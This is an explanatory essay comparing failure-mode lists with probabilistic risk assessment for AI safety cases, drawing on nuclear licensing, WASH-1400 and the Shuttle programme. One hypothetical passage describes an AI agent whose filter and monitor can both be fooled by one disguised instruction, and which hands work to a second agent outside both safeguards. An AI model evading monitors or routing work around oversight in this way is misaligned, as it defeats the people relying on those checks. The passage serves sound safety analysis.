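# Listing Possible Failures versus Estimating Probabilities in AI Safety Cases

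## What a safety case argues and two ways to support it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear power stations, aircraft and autonomous vehicles, usually before a decision to build, license or start using the system. A regulator or other reviewer then judges whether the argument holds. The UK formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have taken up the idea more recently, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety policies.

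A developer can support such an argument in two ways. It can list the ways the system could fail and answer each one without putting a number on the chance of harm (a failure list). Or it can estimate how likely serious harm is and compare the estimate with a limit, usually using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In a PRA, analysts map accident sequences, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities into an estimate of risk. The two approaches overlap because every PRA includes a list of failures.

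### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and a scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary language model. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the model has used up this allowance, the case expires and the developer must write a new one. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outside experts who tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and a record of how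 specialists chose the capabilities to worry about.

The argument in the middle is an inability argument, that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues divide it into a list of capability "red lines" and evidence that the model crosses none of them. Because the claim is numerical and the list is not, a further step has to connect "the model crosses none of these lines" with "less than one in ten million a year". Most of the difficulty is in that step. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

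The developer has the burden of proof, so a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. Showing that the developer followed a design standard or ran the best available tests isn't enough, because the claim is about whether the system is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted the wording of a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

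Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice. Engineers in older industries begin a safety case during design and keep revising it until the system retires. An AI developer who writes one just before release tends to argue that the model is safe because testing found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. They propose basing the safety case on a proper risk assessment, which starts with identifying hazards.

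### Hazard, failure mode and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in a large liner. A failure mode is a specific way in which a component, function or safeguard can fail. For example, a valve can stick open or stick shut, and these two failure modes may have entirely different consequences.

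Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? They write the answers as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where each s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it would do. A footnote in their paper bears directly on the choice between lists and estimates. Take out the probabilities, leaving the pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ), and what remains is their formal definition of hazard. A failure list has the same form. It covers what can happen and what would follow, together with the developer's answer to each entry, and leaves out how likely each entry is. PRA adds the missing column. It cannot add missing rows, and a scenario that is absent from the list has no probability to contribute to the total.

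Kaplan and Garrick also object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death both give 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the full set of probabilities and consequences, plotted as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or more.

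Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that AI developers have mostly kept scenario building and risk estimation separate. They treat scores on dangerous-capability tests as inputs to a risk estimate, and say that a developer who reports only the scores has not shown how harm could occur or how likely it is. In their view, a risk estimate needs scenarios to give a comprehensive picture, and decision-makers need estimates as well as scenarios to weigh one risk against another or against a benefit. They want risk models to inform safety cases but remain distinct from them.

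### Four methods for finding failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part or function could fail and work out what would follow. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission text, applies FMEA to two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If the pair stopped working only when both amplifiers failed independently, the probability would be one in a million. But a short circuit in either amplifier disables the pair. Shorts make up 5% of failures in the example, and another 5% come from 28 miscellaneous modes that the handbook cautiously assumes would also disable the pair. The chance that a single failure disables the pair is then 0.0002, two hundred times the first figure. The whole correction comes from listing the failure modes properly before calculating. The handbook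 also warns that some analysts fill in the form and mistake that for the analysis.

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an unwanted event, such as a reactor's emergency spray failing to start, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst puts the event at the top and connects it to its causes through logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst can then identify the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the top event. If each basic failure has a probability, the analyst can estimate the probability of the top event by multiplying at the AND gates, provided the failures are independent, and adding at the OR gates, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. Vesely and colleagues stress that the tree itself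 is qualitative, even when probabilities are added, and that it includes only the faults the analyst finds credible. A fault tree can therefore be used in a failure list as easily as in a PRA.

An event tree runs the other way, from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. Touzet and colleagues begin one with the release of a model that can write highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the steps before. Analysts often combine the two diagrams, using an event tree for the accident sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard in it, as in the Reactor Safety Study,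 the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled instead of how its parts break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards to prevent, models the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, identifies commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and builds scenarios to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The handbook uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, so an engineer looking only for broken parts would have found none. In a teaching example, Thomas (2024) identifies the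 unsafe command as "disable thruster" while the spacecraft was still in the air, and the cause as misleading feedback.

Analysts still have to think of the scenarios in the last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for doing this, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### Adjectives, bands and distributions

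Analysts can add likelihood to a list of possible failures with varying precision. Verbal ratings are the least precise. According to the risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025), a qualitative assessment generally ends in adjectives, describing the risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk. Probability bands are more precise. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid, with categories of impact on one axis and bands of likelihood on the other. A full probability distribution is more precise still, because it gives the analyst's confidence in every possible value.

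An assessor could call a hypothetical accident "unlikely", put its probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, or give a best estimate of one in 3,000 with 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher than one in 500. If the regulator's limit is one in 1,000, "unlikely" is too vague to compare with it, and the range suggests that the system passes. Only the third answer shows a real chance that the system exceeds the limit. Kaplan and Garrick favour probability distributions for this reason, and treat the uncertainty as part of the risk.

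It is less clear whether anyone can honestly supply such a distribution for a system with no accident record. Leveson and Thomas think that for much of modern engineering, no one can. They argue that an analyst who gives a failure a probability must assume that it happens at random in some statistically describable way, and that neither software nor human operators fit that assumption. The lander's software, for example, would have made the same mistake on every identical descent.

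Kaplan and Garrick would reply that this confuses frequency with probability. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On that definition, an engineer can give a probability that the software contains a fatal mistake, even though it either contains one or doesn't. A shortage of data is no reason to avoid giving a probability, since probability is the tool for reasoning without enough data.

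The reply is logically sound, but it turns the probability into a measure of somebody's belief, which is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. Frontier AI is far from that ideal. AISI describes wide disagreement among researchers about how likely severe harm is and how well particular safety methods work. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, still warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

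### Two safeguards and a failure nobody listed

A hypothetical example shows what each approach can and cannot do. An AI agent works inside a company's network and can cause harm only if two safeguards both fail. One is a filter that blocks dangerous actions, and the other is a monitor that alerts an employee in time to stop the agent. Each safeguard has a 0.01 probability of failing on any one dangerous attempt.

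The author of a failure list would enter "filter misses a dangerous action" and answer it with the monitor, then enter "monitor misses a dangerous action" and answer it with the filter. Both entries have an answer and the list looks finished. An analyst doing a PRA would multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Common-cause failures, in which several things fail because of one shared cause, matter because they "can violate the effects of redundancy", as Rausand and Lundteigen put it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university course notes. Suppose the filter and the monitor both run on the same language model, so that a single cleverly disguised instruction can deceive both, and suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have this shared cause. The shared cause then defeats both safeguards with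 probability 0.001. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each safeguard, still have to coincide by chance:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011.

That is eleven times the earlier answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. With a share of 1% the result would be about 0.0002, and with 50% about 0.005. Testing each safeguard separately would give 0.01 in all of these cases, so those tests cannot supply the share, which is the figure that matters most. Someone carefully listing failures might well include the shared cause too, and the company could respond by moving the monitor to a different model. But the list would not show whether the remaining overlap is trivial or outweighs every other source of risk.

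Suppose nobody listed one failure, in which the agent passes part of its work to a second agent whose actions go through neither safeguard. If this happens on one dangerous attempt in 200, the true probability of harm is about 0.006, more than five times the corrected estimate. Every entry in the failure list still has an answer, and the PRA still comes to 0.0011. The word "only" in the description of the agent was false, and neither method reveals the error because both start from that description.

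Vesely and colleagues describe the same mistake in general terms. Engineers duplicate a component that fails once in a thousand times and calculate a failure probability of one in a million. But events outside their analysis have a probability of one in 10,000, so they believe the system is a hundred times safer than it is. When a calculation produces a probability like 10⁻¹⁶, Vesely and colleagues take it to mean that the system will fail far more often than that, "in a way not considered".

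Kaplan and Garrick give two answers to this. One is that every option's risk analysis is incomplete, so a critic who rejects nuclear reactors for that reason must choose an alternative with the same defect. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats incompleteness as decisive by itself, but it is weaker when one option is familiar and the other is new, because decades of operation tend to expose failures that nobody predicted.

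Their other answer is to add a row to the table called "other", for every scenario the analysts have not thought of, and to estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is that no such failure has occurred so far. In the agent example, suppose the company stages 100 dangerous attempts before release and no unlisted failure occurs. If it began by treating every possible rate of unlisted failure as equally plausible, the theorem gives an average rate of 1 in 102, or about 0.01. That is nine times the contribution of all the listed failures combined. If the company had begun with a strong belief that unlisted failures are rare, the same 100 trials would give a far smaller figure. Adding the row does force the analyst to put a number on the unknown that critics can see and challenge. But with so little evidence, that number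 depends mostly on the analyst's initial belief.

Engineers have met both an incomplete list of failures and an unreliable estimate in a single component. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke in such an event, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move and the smoke could not be effectively directed out of the aircraft. Reviewers of any safety case, whether it rests on a list or an estimate, therefore need to find out which failures it omits and how reliable its numbers are.

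## The Reactor Safety Study and nuclear regulation since 1975

For more than two decades, American regulators judged nuclear reactors against a list of possible accidents without a usable estimate of how likely a serious accident was. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) provided the first such estimate in 1975. Its ranking of the dangers has held up better than its claims about the precision of its estimates.

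### Licensing from a list of accidents

Until January 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history from the nuclear regulator, explains how the AEC licensed a plant. The designer postulated "credible" events that could damage the fuel and release radiation, which engineers called design-basis accidents, and the AEC required safety features to cope with them. Typical examples are a major rupture of the reactor's cooling circuit, the ejection of a control rod, the stoppage of a main coolant pump and the loss of grid power. Designers could ignore a meteor strike because it was not considered credible.

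An application of this kind is a failure list, since it gives an answer for every entry without giving probabilities. But deciding which failures were "credible" still involved judging probability. An engineer who left out meteors had judged them too unlikely to matter, and did not have to say how unlikely they were or where the cut-off lay.

Early regulators made up for what they didn't know with caution. In the late 1940s the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, proposed keeping the public away from any reactor out to a distance of

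miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, where the government made plutonium for weapons, therefore needed an empty zone five miles in radius. The Hanford site was vast, but some of the zones extended past its edge. The committee instead asked General Electric, which operated the reactors, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

General Electric's statisticians then suggested calculating the danger. A 1953 memorandum described a disaster as a series of small malfunctions and mistakes, and proposed estimating the probability of each and combining the results. The company gave up on producing realistic figures within eight months. Its staff could not think of all the paths to failure, and their failure records did not suit the statistical methods. Bartel adds that the statisticians and the reactor engineers did not know each other's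 fields.

Without probabilities, the AEC could publish only the estimated consequences of an accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts, some of whom refused to give a number, and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

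An update in 1965 found that an accident could do more damage than previously estimated, because reactors had become larger. The AEC hired a contractor to put this finding in context by estimating how likely such accidents were, and the estimates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lowest figure means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. AEC staff recognised that the contractor had not dealt properly with common-cause failures, and the agency did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see it in 1970, the AEC refused and promised a new study.

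### Two plants and thousands of accident sequences

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator, published the final version. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. He had warned at the start that a shortage of data might make the results inaccurate.

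Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, Surry (a pressurised water reactor) and Peach Bottom (a boiling water reactor). The team looked for ways the fuel could melt, because only melting fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it can still melt if the cooling fails. The team used event trees to identify thousands of possible accident sequences, and fault trees to estimate the probability that each safety system in a sequence would fail. These estimates drew on data about pumps, pipes, valves, operator errors and maintenance errors. Where the team had too little reactor data, it used figures from other industries.

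One sequence at Surry shows how the calculation worked. It starts when the plant loses power from the grid, which experience suggested would happen about 0.2 times a year. The backup feedwater system, which removes heat from the reactor, then fails with probability 0.00015. Grid power stays off for more than an hour with probability 0.2. So the sequence has a yearly probability of

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or 6 in a million.

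About half the time, power would return within three hours, soon enough to run the equipment that traps radioactivity inside the containment building. Otherwise, the building would burst from overpressure with probability 0.6. The probability of both a melted core and a large release is therefore roughly 2 in a million.

The feedwater figure includes a dependency that simple multiplication would have left out. With grid power available, the system's failure probability is 4 in 100,000. Without grid power, it is nearly four times higher, partly because Surry's two reactors shared a backup generator that could serve only one of them at a time.

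The core-melt entries in the study's tables add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year for Surry and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Peach Bottom. Their average is close to the published estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). At that rate, the 100 reactors the team expected by 1980 would together have a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team gave an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, or between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

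The team then used 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data to estimate how many people would die. It concluded that most core melts would kill nobody. The executive summary gave a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same chance it gave for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city.

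That comparison covered only deaths soon after the accident. The main report also estimated how many people would die of cancer each year for about 30 years afterward. The last column below shows that yearly number multiplied by 30.

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year | Cancer deaths over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 | about 5,000 |
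| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | about 14,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | about 26,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | 45,000 |

For 100 reactors, the first row implies a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that eventually kills about 5,000 people. Counting those deaths makes the danger at least a hundred times greater than the meteor comparison suggests. The summary did mention delayed cancers and correctly noted that they would be hard to detect against the normal rate, but that difficulty doesn't reduce their number.

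The calculation also revealed a fault that engineers could fix. At Surry, two valves in series kept high-pressure reactor water out of low-pressure emergency pipes. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and the failure of the second would then burst the pipes outside the containment building. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of this at 4 in a million per year, which made it the leading source of the largest releases. Testing each valve separately every month would cut that chance by a factor of about 20. By 1978, plants with this arrangement had dealt with the problem.

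### The review group and the error bounds

Nuclear officials used the study's results as reassurance. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chair, compared the chance of a major accident with that of drawing four of a kind twice at poker. In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts, including past critics and defenders, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis.

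Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow and called them, in general, "greatly understated". Lewis repeated the distinction in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

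The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned common-cause failure. To shut down a boiling water reactor, control rods have to slide into the core, and the team needed the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to do so. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the answer is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If one rod's failure means that all the rods fail 1% of the time, the answer is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean:

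√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times the geometric mean. Making the lower bound a million times smaller would also make the geometric mean a thousand times smaller, even with no new information about control rods. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Rasmussen's team used a similar compromise for earthquakes. If an earthquake disables each of two systems with probability 0.001, it disables both with a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand, depending on how closely the failures are linked. The team used the geometric mean of those two values.

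Operating experience provided a rough check on the study's estimate of the chance that the shutdown system would fail when needed. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation, one test, at an American-designed reactor in Germany, had shown the whole system to be inoperable. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance of it being broken when needed is about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000. That is four to five times the study's estimate, though it is based on only one failure.

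Some of the study's errors led it to overestimate risk. Operators can improvise during an accident, as they did during a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant, but the calculation took little account of this. Many of the inputs also carried over cautious assumptions from licensing. Lewis and colleagues had no means of weighing these errors against the ones that understated risk, so they declined to offer a corrected figure.

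Lewis and colleagues did defend the use of expert opinion where data were lacking. They pointed out that betting odds at a racetrack are subjective probabilities and agree remarkably well with results over the long run. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because gamblers find out within minutes whether they were right and reactor engineers almost never do. Lewis and colleagues recognised this limit and asked for extra caution over events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

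The reviewers could not settle whether the study had missed an important accident. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove its list complete but thought a serious omission unlikely. It had expected fires to matter little, and calculated their effect only after the Browns Ferry fire. It found that fires of that kind would add about 20% to the core-melt probability from all other causes, and stood by its original judgement. That addition is small compared with an uncertainty factor of 5. Lewis and colleagues remained unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible.

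The group argued that no list of accidents can be complete in a mathematical sense, so the useful test is whether an analyst can show that the omissions are small. By September 1978 nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the total. This reassured some members, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The physicist Frank von Hippel went further, doubting that anyone could add up so many known and unknown sequences and be confident that the total was far below what experience alone could establish.

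Operating experience alone could establish very little about the rate of core melts. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation of the largest reactors, with no core melts. When no events occur in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in 100 per reactor-year. Confirming a rate of one in 20,000 in the same way would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors. The evidence that the rate was as low as one in 20,000 therefore came entirely from the analysis.

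Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the agency's response on 18 January. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Newspapers reported the withdrawal, with headlines such as "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study" in *The New York Times*.

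### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, equipment that circulated water through the secondary cooling system failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps also failed, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Reactor water escaped through the valve. As the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil, and the steam shook the main coolant pumps. The operators switched the pumps off, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

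Engineers classify the accident as a small loss of coolant, and it began with a transient, a disturbance that requires a reactor to shut down. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small losses of coolant, transients and human error as important contributors to risk. In the category that contained most of the core-melt probability it estimated for Surry, the smallest class of pipe breaks contributed about 2 in 100,000 a year and large breaks about 3 in a million. In licensing, regulators had emphasized the large break, which Bartel calls "the ultimate in design-basis accidents". Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the study's findings.

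This is the best evidence from the nuclear industry for adding probabilities to a list of possible failures. A regulator who works only from a list of design-basis accidents tends to concentrate on the one with the most frightening consequences, even when the list includes small breaks as well as large ones, because the list doesn't show that a milder event is several times more likely to melt the core.

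However, the study did not predict the Three Mile Island accident in detail. It lists a relief valve that fails to close, but its table of leading sequences for Surry includes that failure only in combination with a failure to shut the reactor down. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down without trouble. The study was right about which classes of accident deserved attention, but an inspector could not have learned from an analysis of Surry exactly what would go wrong at Three Mile Island.

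### Did the accident refute the estimate?

The expected number of core melts is the yearly rate multiplied by the number of reactor-years. With the 300 reactor-years counted in 1978, the study's central estimate gives

300 × 1/20,000 = 0.015.

If the rate was one in 20,000, the chance of seeing a core melt by then was about 1.5%. At one in 4,000, the top of the study's range, the chance was about 7%, and at one in 1,000 it was about 26%. An accident that early therefore favours a rate of one in 1,000 over one in 20,000 by about 17 to 1. This is substantial evidence but not proof, since it comes from a single event.

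The result also depends on which reactors and accidents are counted. The figure of 300 reactor-years covers only the largest commercial reactors, while the 659 that NRC staff used for the shutdown system include foreign plants and raise the expected number of core melts to 0.033. Rasmussen's team assumed that a melted core would eventually breach the containment building, but at Three Mile Island only part of the core melted and very little radiation escaped. Excluding the accident for that reason leaves no core melts in the count. The study also analyzed only two plants, and Three Mile Island Unit 2 was not one of them. Lewis and colleagues had already objected to extending the results from two reactors to a hundred, because the others differed. Many boiling water reactors, for instance, lacked an automatic pump trip that cut one of Peach Bottom's accident probabilities by a factor of 10.

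The width of the error bounds matters as much as the central figure. The study's one in 20,000 was a median, so the true rate was as likely to be above it as below. If the uncertainty follows the lognormal curve that the team used, with a 90% chance that the true rate is within a factor of 5 of the median, the average rate is one in 12,400. The chance of a core melt in 300 reactor-years is then a little over 2%. If the factor is 50 instead, with the same median, the average rate rises to about one in 1,200 and the chance of a core melt to about 9%. A regulator who accepted the median but believed the reviewers about the error bounds would have been much less surprised by Three Mile Island. Understating uncertainty in a case like this makes the system look safer, because possible errors on the high side add far more risk than those on the low side remove.

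The industry's analysts disagreed with the reviewers about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the review with earlier work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low. It agreed with Lewis on the main point, that the error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13. If the factor of 12 applied to core melts, Three Mile Island would have been about a one in 500 event. *WASH-1400* (1981), a *Nuclear Technology* paper comparing the predictions with operating experience, reports a milder industry view, that the bounds were perhaps understated but "not necessarily" greatly so.

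### Probabilities as one input among several

The NRC had set rules for using these numbers before the accident. Hendrie enclosed instructions that allowed staff to compare one accident sequence or one design with another if the data were good enough. The staff could not use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. Anyone at the agency who sent out a copy of the study had to enclose the Lewis review.

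The reasoning behind the first rule is sound. If a PRA overstates the reliability of every pump by the same factor, a comparison between two designs with similar pumps may still be correct even though the total risk estimate for each is wrong. The comparison becomes unreliable when the error affects one design more than the other, for example when one depends heavily on a shared cause of failure that the analyst has left out.

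After Three Mile Island, researchers worked on the gaps the reviewers had found, with separate programmes on earthquakes, fires and human error. A German team applied similar techniques to the Biblis plant and got similar results. Regulation changed more slowly. In 1975 the study had identified loss of all electric power as an important route to a core melt, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The agency formally endorsed the use of PRA in a 1995 policy statement and followed it with Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998.

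The NRC calls its present approach "risk-informed", meaning it combines calculated probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement. Under a purely risk-based approach, it would decide from the probabilities alone. The agency's review plan for new applications still includes the design-basis accidents, so designers must address each one. Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture in all five industries they compared (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations). Each has firm requirements for events it treats as unacceptable and uses probabilities for the wider range of risks.

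Critics doubt that judgement limits reliance on the numbers as much as the term implies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* accuses the NRC of approving cuts in safety margins based on incomplete and inaccurate probability assessments, and asks it to stop until the assessments improve. It objects that the assessments assume plants meet all safety requirements and have no design problems, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year and hundreds of design problems. It adds that the assessments assume pressure vessels cannot fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant had to close because radiation had made its vessel brittle.

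The last two complaints do not quite fit the original study. Rasmussen's team drew on failure data that included design errors, and it estimated the chance of a pressure vessel rupturing at one in 10 million a year. The rate would have had to be about 100 times higher to affect the result. The complaint about violations is harder to answer, because a fault tree describes the plant as the analyst believes it to be. If the staff have quietly departed from their procedures, as they had with the maintenance at Three Mile Island, the arithmetic can be correct but not apply to the plant as it is actually run.

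By 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had repeated the exercise for five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, in a report called NUREG-1150. Rasmussen sat on the panel that reviewed a draft for the NRC. Analysts had by then discovered failures that the 1975 study had recognised poorly or not at all. The NRC mentions leaking seals on the reactor coolant pumps, dependencies between systems and further common-cause mechanisms. Experience had also revealed new ways for operators to recover before the core melted. NUREG-1150 advises caution about any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of the uncertainties that remain in probabilistic risk assessment.

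Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review and then ran the NRC's research office, took a more generous view in 2015. He thought the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the pump seals unless they count as a new cause of a familiar accident, a small loss of coolant. Counting them that way may be reasonable, and it suggests why the study aged well. Its categories were broad enough to include failures it had not identified, although its probabilities for those categories were too low by whatever the missing failures would have added.

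Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration for estimating catastrophic risks from AI. They warn, however, that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance, which they consider a poor fit for language models working in open-ended settings. The study's team had reasons specific to reactors for thinking its list of failures was nearly complete. It knew where all the significant radioactivity in a plant was, it understood the physics of melting fuel, and it knew that a large release required the fuel to melt, however the accident began. An AI developer who wants to borrow the method needs to find a comparable event that every catastrophe must involve, or else explain how to be confident in an estimate of the total risk without one.

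## The Space Shuttle's critical items list and NASA's later use of probabilities

When the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA based its decisions about it on a long list of possible failures rather than on anything like the Reactor Safety Study. The list included a written justification for each serious failure that NASA had decided to accept. One entry described the failure that destroyed the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven.

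### Why NASA preferred a list

NASA's distrust of probabilities went back to the Apollo programme. According to a much-repeated account, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%, and NASA's administrator ended the work because he feared the harm the figure could do if it became public. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If the chance of success had been 5%, the probability of a record at least that good would have been about one in ten million.

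The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an outside audit of NASA's safety methods, gives a more technical reason for the decision not to calculate failure probabilities. NASA lacked a large body of failure statistics. The decision made this shortage worse, because it left the agency with little reason to collect the data or hire statisticians.

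FMEA avoided the problem because it needs no failure rates, so engineers could apply it even to a part that had never flown.

### Grades and waivers

NASA's contractors applied FMEA to the Shuttle's flight hardware and to the ground equipment connected to it. They graded each failure by its worst possible effect.

| Grade | Worst effect |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| Criticality 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, if the backup also fails |
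| Criticality 2 | Loss of the mission |
| Criticality 2R | Loss of the mission, if the backup also fails |
| Criticality 3 | Anything less serious |

The first four grades made up the Critical Items List. The analysis did not cover software or treat human error as a cause of failure.

NASA required most subsystems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the Shuttle could suffer one failure and still end its mission safely. If an item did not meet this requirement and engineers could not feasibly redesign it, they asked for a waiver. The request included a "retention rationale", which set out the item's design, tests, inspections and failure history as reasons for flying with it. A series of review boards then considered the request.

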